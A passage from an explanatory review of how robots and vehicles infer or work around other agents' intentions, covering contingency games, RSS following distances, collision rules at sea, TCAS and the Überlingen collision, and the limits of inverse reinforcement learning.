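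The totals exaggerate the benefit of modelling cooperation, because the best planner met fewer dense crowds. Only 21 of its 108 runs fell in the four densest bands, compared with 58 of 126 for the planner without cooperation. With the other planner's mix of crowds and its own measured failure rate in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still only half the rate of the planner without cooperation. Both planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder.

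### When people don't make room

A robot that relies on people to cooperate takes a risk, because they may ignore it. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports that robots contributed more than people to avoiding collisions at both sites studied. At one site, people were on average "not even minimally cooperative", which is a problem for planners that expect people and robots to contribute equally.

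The robot's size may be part of the explanation, since people cooperated less with a small robot than with a massive one. In the cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues also found that people in a crowd hardly noticed their first robot, so they built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

People also differ from one another. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that one pedestrian may slow down for a robot while another doesn't react. Many simulated crowds used for training lack this variety, because the pedestrians either all ignore the robot or all respond to it by the same rule.

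*Frozone* (2020) is designed to keep a robot from freezing without assuming that pedestrians will cooperate. It identifies the pedestrians who are likely to make the robot freeze, so that the robot can avoid them early. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre.

A planner can also keep moving by accepting smaller gaps, but it may then collide with people instead of freezing. In simulations for *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot kept about a metre from people when there was one person per 120 square metres. With five times as many people, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. Even that crowd was far thinner than the one in the cafeteria. Results from different studies are hard to compare, and *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations don't report tests in crowds denser than those used in development.

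### Contingency games

Predicting cooperation helps an observer find a path, but the observer may still not know which of several things another agent will do. It can often start with a movement that suits every possibility and decide the rest later. The robot car in Jain and colleagues' junction experiment used this kind of plan, called a contingency plan.

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, combined such plans with game theory. A *contingency game* works as follows:

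1. List the other agent's possible intentions and assign each a probability from the current belief.
2. For each intention, work out plans for the observer and the other agent that form an equilibrium.
3. Require the observer's plans to be identical until the *branching time*, when it expects to know the intention.
4. Within that limit, choose the observer's plans to minimise the expected cost.
5. Carry out the first step, update the belief and the branching time, and start again.

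The observer's part of the problem is to

minimise Σ b(θ) × J(observer's plan for θ, other agent's plan for θ)

such that the observer's actions before the branching time are the same for every θ

where b(θ) is the belief and J is the observer's cost. A game solver computes all the plans together.

The shared part usually favours the more likely intentions, since they have more weight in the sum. But it must leave a safe continuation for every intention with a probability above zero. For example, the car behind the cyclist could move slightly towards the overtaking position, as long as it could still brake if the cyclist turned across its path.

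### Branching too early or too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from a pedestrian in the road who may walk on or turn back. At full braking, 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it can wait up to two seconds before braking. If the pedestrian's intention becomes clear after 1.5 seconds, the car can hold its speed until then and still have 15 metres to stop, which takes only two-thirds of full braking.

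If the planner sets the branching time too late, the car is needlessly slow. At the extreme, the planner assumes it will never learn the intention, so one sequence of actions has to be safe whichever way the pedestrian goes. Both sides of the road are then effectively blocked, and the car starts slowing down at once.

If the branching time is the present moment, the plans share no part, so the car has to commit to one. When both intentions are equally likely, that choice puts the car on a collision course half the time. A branching time that is slightly too early is less dangerous because the car replans several times a second. But if the branching time is always a fraction of a second away, the car can keep putting off braking until it has to brake at full force.

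Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time by predicting the other agent's next actions under each possible intention. They calculate when those actions would make the observer confident of the intention, and use the latest of these times. With two possible intentions, "confident" means about 96% sure.

In simulation, they tested a car meeting a pedestrian in the road and a car overtaking another that might change lanes. Each test used 70 starting positions and five levels of randomness in human behaviour. Contingency games failed in fewer than 1% of runs. Committing to the most likely intention, or assuming that others would keep their current velocity, led to significantly more failures. Planning as if the uncertainty would never end also failed in fewer than 1% of runs, but it made the car less efficient.

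Much of the gain in efficiency depended on estimating the branching time well. A version of the planner that always expected to be certain of the intention one step later did worse, and one that used the true branching time, worked out in hindsight, did better. Real people would be harder to predict than the simulated ones, who acted according to solutions of the same kind of game that the planner used to predict them, and whose true intention was always on the planner's list of possible intentions.

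### Adding long-term goals

A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can stay safe but never reach its destination. Two warehouse robots may keep giving way to each other, or a car may miss its motorway exit. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) addresses this by adding a second layer of planning. The upper layer turns long-term rules into limits and targets for each situation and supplies the relevant intentions. The lower layer solves a contingency game for that situation.

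They also wrote a much faster solver. Planning 30 steps ahead at a pedestrian crossing took 8 milliseconds on average, compared with more than 1.7 seconds for the older solvers tested. The new solver treats the limits as penalties to minimise, and its paths differed slightly from the reference solutions.

In a test with real robots, one robot had to enter an area it was not allowed to share with another. Without the contingency game, it drove in and broke the rule when the other robot arrived. With the game, it anticipated the other robot's arrival and stayed out. It also entered sooner after the other robot left, because it had started moving when it predicted the departure. In a simulated highway test, a car using an ordinary controller with a short planning horizon pulled out in front of a faster car, while one using the contingency game did not. These are individual demonstrations, so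 they don't show how often the method fails.

Some rules about what to avoid might conflict with the robot's current target, so the planner takes a shortcut and enforces them only when its belief in the relevant situation exceeds a threshold. This could also bring back the problem with the cyclist, because if the threshold is too high, the planner will ignore an unlikely intention even when the result could be a crash.

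### Learning different intentions at different times

The original contingency game has a single branching time, even with several agents. Suppose a robot has to pass two pedestrians, one behind the other. It may learn what the first will do after one second but need three seconds to learn what the second will do. If it branches after one second, it commits too early on the second pedestrian, but if it waits for three, it can't use what it has already learned about the first.

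In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) give each pedestrian a separate branching time. If two pedestrians each have two possible intentions, there are four combinations, each with its own plan. All four plans start the same way, split into two groups when the first pedestrian's intention becomes clear, and split again when the second's does. The second split can come at a different time in each group, because the first pedestrian's choice may affect how soon the second's becomes clear.

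They compared the two designs in 100 pairs of simulations with identical starting conditions:

| | One branching time | Separate branching times |
|---|---|---|
| Robot passed both pedestrians safely in time | 66% | 94% |
| Average computing time per step | 1.72 s | 0.46 s |

In the 62 cases where both designs succeeded, separate branching times reduced the robot's cost by 15% and made its movements smoother. Four runs succeeded only with a single branching time. The new design's other failures mostly occurred when the pedestrians were close together and wanted to go in opposite directions. In some, the robot stopped because its plan did not account for the second pedestrian. In others, the solver had not converged on a consistent plan, and the robot broke the safety limit.

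Both designs were too slow to run in real time, because computing each simulated step took longer than the 0.2 seconds it represented. The number of combinations of intentions also grows quickly with the number of vehicles. In a demonstration with four other vehicles and 16 combinations, the median computing time was 2.14 seconds per step.

### Nudging to find out

These contingency games estimate when an intention will become clear, but they don't choose actions to make it clear sooner. Planning for what each action might reveal is usually too complex to compute exactly. In a simple case, the robot at the narrow corridor could edge forward to see whether the other robot slowed down. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues similarly proposed that automated cars could nudge into a human driver's lane to see how the driver responds.

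Suppose a car wants to merge in front of a driver who has a 50% chance of being the kind who yields. Merging saves 10 seconds if the driver yields and loses 60 if the car has to brake and drop back. Merging at once would lose 25 seconds on average. Nudging toward the lane first takes one second. It makes 80% of yielding drivers slow down, but only 5% of the others.

If the car merges only when the driver slows, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and has to drop back with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The expected gain is 0.4 × 10 − 0.025 × 60 − 1 = 1.5 seconds. Nudging is therefore better than either merging at once or staying in lane.

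This calculation leaves out the risk to the other driver. If one nudge in 500 caused a crash, and a crash again counted as 1,000 seconds, the risk would add an expected loss of 2 seconds per nudge, more than the gain. Even when the total is positive, the car gets the benefit while the other driver bears part of the risk without agreeing to it. The car can reduce the danger by nudging only when both vehicles have room to recover, or by making smaller nudges, though these may reveal less.

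Probing can also change the behaviour the observer is trying to measure. In the cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues' robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path when someone was in its way. One person noticed and kept moving to stay in front of it, which the researchers called the "robot dance". An observer could easily have concluded that this person wanted to go wherever the robot was facing.

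How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. If the observer wants to know how the driver reacts to merging, the response to a nudge is direct evidence. It is much weaker evidence of the driver's destination or preferred speed, because a driver may brake from surprise or speed up from annoyance. A probe can also have lasting effects. In the earlier example, the partner stopped cooperating permanently after the observer failed to cooperate once.

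### Moving to get a better view

An observer can sometimes move to where it can see better and so learn more without provoking a reaction. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) studied an observer that chooses its movements to identify another agent's goal.

The observer learns little about the agent's goal by watching a spot on the way to every possible goal, however likely the agent is to pass through it. Watching a spot on the way to only one goal is informative even if the agent never appears there, because the agent's absence is evidence against that goal. The observer therefore keeps a joint belief about the agent's location and goal, and updates that belief whether or not it sees the agent.

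The observer chooses its next move using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It simulates a move, draws from its belief a possible goal and position for the agent, works out what it would see, and updates the belief. It repeats this 100 times, exploring the more promising moves further. The score for a simulated belief is mainly the sum of its squared probabilities, which rewards confidence. A belief of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.38, while one of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.66.

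The researchers tested this on grids with obstacles and three possible goals. The observer could see only a five-by-five patch of squares in front of it. The agent took routes that looked inefficient because some squares carried penalties that the observer didn't know about. The table shows how often the observer gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the end, with 50 tasks in each column.

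| Observer | Small grid, starts near | Small grid, starts far | Large grid, starts near | Large grid, starts far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, standard recognition | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Finds and follows the agent, standard recognition | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the agent's likeliest position, joint belief | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Tree search, joint belief | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

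Tree search did much better than moving at random, but part of the gain came from the joint belief. When Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of recognition to the same observations, the joint belief did better in every setting. Planning ahead added little, as heading for the agent's most likely position was often as good as tree search, and twice as successful when the agent started far away on the large grid. In that setting, tree search reached only about four steps ahead on average, which was often too few for the observer to find the agent.

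The agent in these tests didn't know it was being observed and never reacted to the observer. The observer could also pass over obstacles. These conditions might hold for a drone flying high above its target, but a robot that follows someone along a corridor to learn where they are going is more likely to affect where they go.

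## Avoiding conflict without relying on inferred intentions

An observer can sometimes avoid a conflict without inferring another agent's intentions. It can leave room for anything the other agent might do, follow a rule both agents know, obey an instruction coordinated with the other agent's, or rely on the other agent to announce its plan. Each method instead assumes something about the other agent, and can fail if that assumption is false.

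### Everywhere the other agent could be

A *reachable set* contains every position an agent could occupy at a given time, based on its current position and speed and on limits to how fast it can move, brake and turn. If the observer's path stays outside the set at every moment, the observer and the agent can't collide, whatever the agent intends.

The sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who can't exceed 2 metres per second will be within a circle of 13 square metres after one second, and of 113 square metres after three. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared will be 7.5 to 12.5 metres further on after one second, and 10 to 52.5 metres after three. With several such agents nearby, the sets can cover the whole road and cause the freezing robot problem.

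Designers can shrink the sets by leaving out actions that break traffic rules, such as driving into the oncoming lane. This gives the observer more room, but protects it only from agents that obey those rules.

### A safe following distance

Careful drivers make a similar compromise. They allow for the car ahead braking hard, but not for it stopping dead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this into a formula as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

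d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* during that time, then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

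Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the response time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car never hits the car in front if it starts at a safe distance and always follows this rule. Each time the distance becomes unsafe, the car's response restores a safe distance or brings it to a stop without a collision.

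The proof holds regardless of why the driver in front brakes. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that considering the worst case removes the need to estimate intentions. The car can also work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which is much easier than solving a game that involves all of them.

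Another advantage of a proof is that it doesn't require crash statistics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes only one death per billion hours, and that any change to its planning software would require driving those miles again.

### What the distance costs

The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If it brakes harder, the cars may collide. A higher value of *B* covers more cases, but fewer cars fit on the road. The table keeps the other figures from the example and assumes that each car is 5 metres long.

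| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| It could stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. They also reject a stricter rule for changing lanes, because a car that waited for a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust would block traffic. Even the standard response can reduce comfort and fuel efficiency, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022).

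RSS is meant to stop a car from causing accidents, but the car can still be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars beside it steer into it. When two cars are driving towards each other in one lane, both have to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved a safe distance for this case too, but the responsibility is shared, so one car can't guarantee safety alone. Braking may also be unsafe, as it was when the Cruise car in San Francisco stopped in the junction.

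### Sharing the correction

In *reciprocal collision avoidance*, which Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2011, each robot makes half of the change needed to avoid a collision. Each robot measures the other's position and velocity, and works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within the next few seconds. If the current relative velocity is one of them, the robot finds the smallest change *u* to the relative velocity that would prevent the collision. It then changes its velocity by at least *u*/2, and the method assumes the other robot will change by −*u*/2. Because the two changes point in opposite directions, the robots don't dodge to the same side.

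Suppose robots A and B are five seconds from meeting head-on and must pass a metre apart. If both follow the rule, each moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second and they pass safely.

If B keeps going straight, A's first correction is only half of what is needed, and each later update corrects half of the remaining shortfall. If A updates once a second, its sideways speed rises from 0.10 to 0.16, 0.20, 0.24 and finally 0.27 metres per second. By the time they meet, it has moved 97 centimetres, 3 centimetres less than it needs to. With two updates a second, it would be only a millimetre short.

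If B makes none of the correction, A may therefore need to do little more than swerve more sharply, provided that it starts early. If A first notices B one second before they meet and has time for only one update, it moves half a metre and they collide. In dense crowds, there may be no velocity that avoids everyone, so the robot has to choose the least dangerous one. The assumption that both sides share the correction equally is doubtful for people, who did less than robots to avoid collisions in the navigation study described earlier.

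### The rules of the road at sea

Ships usually divide the responsibility unequally. Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), an overtaking ship gives way, and so does a ship crossing paths with another on its starboard (right) side. The other ship *stands on*, keeping its course and speed. When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. Like ride-through standards for data centres, the regulations prescribe part of an agent's reaction rule so that others don't have to infer it.

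But the regulations leave much to judgement. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules lack specific, measurable quantities. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (November 2026) still lists interpreting the rules and turning them into algorithms as a challenge.

Some crews also fail to follow the rules. In *Collision Regulations*, published by CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme, a mariner describes slowing down sharply to avoid a ship that should have given way. The mariner says they regularly see such failures in the Dover Strait and the English Channel.

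A stand-on ship therefore has to judge whether the other ship will give way. The regulations don't permit it to manoeuvre until the other ship is clearly failing to act, but if it waits too long, it may have no room left to avoid a collision.

*Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022), by Sverre Rothmund and colleagues, models another ship's intentions with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that the observer updates as the encounter develops. The network includes whether the other ship intends to comply, what kind of encounter its crew think they are in, what distance they consider safe, and how early they think they need to act. The method can therefore account for a ship that is holding its course because its crew believe they still have plenty of time.

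At each step, the network lowers the probability of combinations of these intentions that conflict with the ship's movements. If a ship keeps turning to port in a head-on meeting, for example, its crew probably either don't intend to comply or see the encounter differently. The network also includes the possibility of behavior the model doesn't cover.

*Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control* (Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on recorded encounters. The model could distinguish a ship that failed to give way from one that gave way in the wrong direction, and could recognise when the wrong ship had given way. It was weaker at judging when an encounter had begun.

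Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction*, added shallow water and planned routes, since a crew may avoid turning to starboard because of rocks on that side. They used 1,377 recorded encounters to estimate what crews consider a safe distance and ample time, and gave each ship a 98% prior probability of intending to comply.

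With such a high prior, an observer needs strong evidence to conclude that a ship won't give way. Suppose that, at a certain distance, 5% of complying ships and 90% of the others would still be on their original course. If a ship has not turned at that distance, the probability that it doesn't intend to comply rises from 2% to 27%. If it has not turned at a distance where only 1% of complying ships would be on their original course, the probability is 65%. The stand-on ship has to decide how long to wait for better evidence, since waiting leaves it less time to act.

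In one recorded encounter, two ships met head-on and one turned to port, towards its next waypoint, instead of to starboard. Within three minutes, the model had ruled out that this ship was making a correct avoidance manoeuvre, and it favoured paths towards the waypoint. This is only modest evidence that the model works, because Mahipala and colleagues illustrate its overall performance with three encounters from the dataset that supplied the priors, and they worked out each ship's waypoint from its recorded track.

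Planners can directly use beliefs about what other agents intend. *Risk-based Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance Considering Obstacle Intentions* (2020) accounts for several possible intentions, including whether a ship will comply. In *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024), the observer's boat also chooses movements that help reveal how another vessel intends to pass.

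### Matched instructions in the air

Pilots of converging aircraft have much less time than ships' crews to interpret each other's movements. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives them complementary instructions. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter NOV* (2022), it warns a crew about another aircraft between 20 and 48 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate by radio to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Neither crew needs to know where the other is going, but each relies on the other to follow its instructions.

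On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German bureau that investigates air accidents.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
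| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb, but the Tupolev crew begin to descend |
| 34 | Boeing crew begin to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
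| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued an instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict too late, and did not hear the Boeing crew report its descent.

According to the BFU, the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately. Because only one crew did, both aircraft descended by about 1,100 feet and remained on a collision course. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below it. When only one crew follows a coordinated pair of instructions, the result can therefore be worse than if neither crew had received one.

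TCAS can reverse an advisory if the other aircraft moves the wrong way, which requires a simple inference about whether the other crew is obeying. It issued no reversal at Überlingen. Its developers had already designed a change to the reversal logic, and a simulation for the investigation showed that the changed system would have issued a reversal to the Boeing crew. If they had obeyed, the aircraft would have passed safely.

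Lincoln Laboratory (2018), an American research centre that helps test the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS, describes a revision proposed in 2004 to deal with aircraft that don't follow their advisories. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, version 7.1 of TCAS is better at reversing its advisories, such as from "climb" to "descend", when one aircraft follows another up or down.

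A newer system, ACAS X, chooses its advisories from tables computed in advance with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, reports that in simulations the ACAS Xa version made near-collisions about 20% less likely than TCAS version 7.1 did, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), TCAS version 7.1 and ACAS Xa/Xo are the only such systems currently mandated in Europe.

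### Messages between vehicles

Road vehicles can announce their positions and plans by radio. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, describe what the standard messages contain:

- Awareness messages give a vehicle's position, speed and heading, and related messages warn of hazards.
- Collective perception messages describe objects the sender has detected, such as a pedestrian the receiver can't see.
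- Manoeuvre coordination messages give planned paths, commitments and requests.

Only the last kind states an intention. The others give the receiver better data, but it still has to infer what the sender will do.

Even a stated intention is useful only if the message arrives in time and is true. In dense traffic, a crowded radio channel can delay or drop messages. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second. If it instead brakes at 8 metres per second squared during that time, the speed in a half-second-old message will be 4 metres per second too high. A faulty or malicious sender may also report objects that don't exist, or signal that it will give way and then keep going.

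An observer can therefore treat a message as one more piece of evidence about the sender. Suppose an approaching car is equally likely to yield or not, and that 99% of cars that yield announce that they will, but so do 10% of cars that don't yield. An announcement raises the probability of yielding from 0.5 to 0.91. Suppose also that 95% of yielding cars slow down by a certain point, but only 10% of the others do. If the car that made the announcement hasn't slowed by then, the probability falls to 0.35.

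Hu and colleagues argue that lost, outdated and malicious messages are still reasons to study how to infer intentions from behaviour. Vehicles also need a local fallback for when remote information arrives too late. A system that depended entirely on messages could not predict what a cyclist who sends none will do.

### Motion that others can read

An agent can also move in a way that makes its own intention easier to infer. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished *predictable* motion, which matches what people expect when they know the goal, from *legible* motion, which helps them infer the goal early. The two can conflict when, for example, a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring cups. A direct reach is predictable, but people can tell which cup the arm is reaching for sooner if it first curves away from the other one.

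Dragan and colleagues measured legibility by how much probability someone watching would give to the true goal, with early moments counting most:

legibility = Σ P(goal | path up to time t) × (T − t) / Σ (T − t)

where T is the duration of the movement. The probabilities come from the extra cost of each goal, as in goal recognition, but here the robot applies the calculation to its own path.

Suppose a robot starts opposite the midpoint between two doors, which are 2 metres apart on a wall 10 metres away, and heads for the right-hand one. Halfway along the direct path, it is half a metre to the right of where it started. With equal priors and a β of 5 per metre, an observer would give the right-hand door a probability of 0.73. If the robot instead passes through a point one metre further right, the probability is 0.94. The detour adds only 20 centimetres, or about 2%, to its journey.

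In the experiment, people watched videos of a moving dot, a robot and a person reaching for one of two objects, and stopped each video when they thought they knew the goal. Overall, they identified the goal sooner and more accurately when the motion was legible. This supports the idea that a longer path can communicate better. But the viewers only had to watch, and they knew both possible goals. Someone busy with another task may not notice the signal, and a large detour may suggest a goal the robot doesn't have.

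### How the methods compare with inference

| Method | What must be known | What happens if the assumption is false | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring intentions | Possible intentions and the behaviour each produces | Observer may plan for the wrong action | Little if the inference is right |
| Reachable sets | Physical or legal limits on movement | Collision possible if the agent exceeds them | Often a lot, as every path may be blocked |
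| RSS | Speeds, distances and braking limits | Collision possible if the front car brakes too hard | Longer gaps and sometimes hard braking |
| Reciprocal avoidance | Positions, velocities and a shared rule | Sharper swerve, or a collision if it starts late | Small changes of course |
| Rules at sea | Type of encounter and who gives way | Stand-on ship loses time before acting | A detour or delay, mostly for one ship |
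| Matched instructions | Position of the other aircraft and that its crew will obey | Both aircraft may move the same way | An occasional change of height |
| Messages | That the sender is reliable and the message current | Observer acts on a wrong plan | Very little |
| Legible motion | Which goals the other agent considers possible | The other agent misses or misreads the signal | A slightly longer path |

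Methods that need the least cooperation tend to reduce performance the most. A planner that uses reachable sets can share a road with an unfamiliar vehicle, but it may hardly move. Matched instructions and messages reduce performance little, but an uncooperative partner can make them misleading.

### Using several methods together

Practical designs often use one method to choose an efficient plan and another to reject it if it is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a learned planner that chooses manoeuvres, such as overtaking, within the limits set by RSS. If the planner misjudges another driver, the mistake should cause only delay or discomfort, as long as the assumptions of RSS hold.

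In 2020, Christian Pek and colleagues built a similar check from reachable sets. Their car follows a planned path only if it also has a fallback that is safe against anything other road users could legally do. In tests on recordings of critical moments in city traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users.

Ships can combine messages with inference. *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic* (Mahipala, Tran and colleagues, 2026) extends a system that lets uncrewed ships coordinate with one another. Crewed ships often lack the necessary equipment, so the new version predicts their responses with a Bayesian network. It has worked in simulation so far.

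Agents also need to know which method takes priority when two disagree. At Überlingen, either instruction to the Tupolev crew could have prevented the collision if the Boeing crew had received a compatible one. The BFU found that the rules about TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says resolution advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The car designs set the priority in advance by letting the safety check override the planner's decision to proceed.

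## What observed behaviour cannot reveal

Safety checks and shared rules are useful partly because inference has limits that better sensors and more data don't remove. Some of these limits apply even when the other agent isn't hiding its intentions.

### Many objectives, one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the modern form of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They identified a key issue, "degeneracy", in which a large set of objectives can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out the extreme case, an objective that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

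Ng and Russell suggested choosing the objective under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero objective, but it doesn't show that the chosen objective is the true one.

More plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. Suppose a warehouse robot can reach its dock either by a ramp and then an aisle or by a long corridor, and it always takes the ramp. The table shows two objectives that would explain this choice, each written as the penalty the robot assigns to each part of the trip.

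| | Ramp | Each aisle | Corridor | Ramp route today | Ramp route with two aisles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dislikes ramps | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Robot dislikes aisles | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

An objective that penalises ramps and one that penalises aisles both fit the robot's current behaviour perfectly. But if builders add a second aisle to the ramp route, a robot with the ramp penalty will keep using that route, while one with the aisle penalty will switch to the corridor.

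The two objectives differ only in when the robot pays. Moving a cost from one step to the next leaves the total unchanged, and there are endless ways to do this. If r(s, a) is the agent's reward for action *a* in situation *s*, then any function h gives another reward that fits equally well:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next situation, E is the average over possible next situations, and γ is the discount factor. In the warehouse, γ is 1, and h is 3 at the start of the aisle and 0 elsewhere. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that r and r′ produce the same behaviour in the surroundings the observer has watched, but may produce different behaviour once actions have different effects. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that more data from the same surroundings can't separate r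 from r′, however rich the data.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

One remedy is to assume a value for one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction and pay for each episode. A reader can always stop, so the researchers set the value of stopping at zero, which let them work out the value of reading on. In the warehouse, an observer that knew the true penalty for using the ramp could tell which objective was right. If it assumed the wrong penalty, it could still fit the robot's observed behaviour perfectly, but it would mispredict how the robot responds to a second aisle.

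Another remedy is to watch the agent in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover the reward, up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them. The proof assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula. The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid layouts with the same features. One layout yields a reward that works in both, while the other leaves an ambiguity that even unlimited feedback can't remove.

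Rawat and Rust recount 2018 experiments by Fu and colleagues on a simulated four-legged robot. One method imitated expert walking without separating the lasting reward from the effects of the robot's surroundings and body, and it failed completely when the experimenters disabled two legs. Another method estimated the two parts separately, and its reward allowed the robot to learn a new crawling gait. The guarantee for this second method covers only environments without chance and rewards that depend on the situation but not on the action.

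An observer may not need to resolve the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that the ambiguity, like a wrong goal or a wrong type, does no harm if every objective that fits the observed behaviour leads to the same result in use. Google fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million trips, and according to Rawat and Rust it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Such a model can be useful even if its 360 million parameters don't match what travellers care about.

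As a practical check, an observer can predict the agent's next move under several objectives that fit its past behaviour. If the predictions agree, the observer can act on them. Otherwise, it needs more evidence or a plan that is safe whichever prediction is right.

### Preferences or mistakes

These remedies assume that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its objective. A delivery robot that takes a longer route every day may be choosing it because the street is quieter, or it may be trying to take the fastest route with an out-of-date map.

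Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy:

π = p(R)

For any reward whatever, some planner would produce the observed policy. The delivery robot's behaviour, for example, fits all of these explanations:

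- It is perfectly rational, and all it wants is to perform exactly the actions it performs.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- It wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the worst thing for its own purposes.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

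Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even distinguish an objective from its opposite. An observer can take any sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour and reverse both the reward and the planner, so that the agent seeks what it likes least. The reversed explanation produces the same behaviour, and the program that describes it is only slightly longer.

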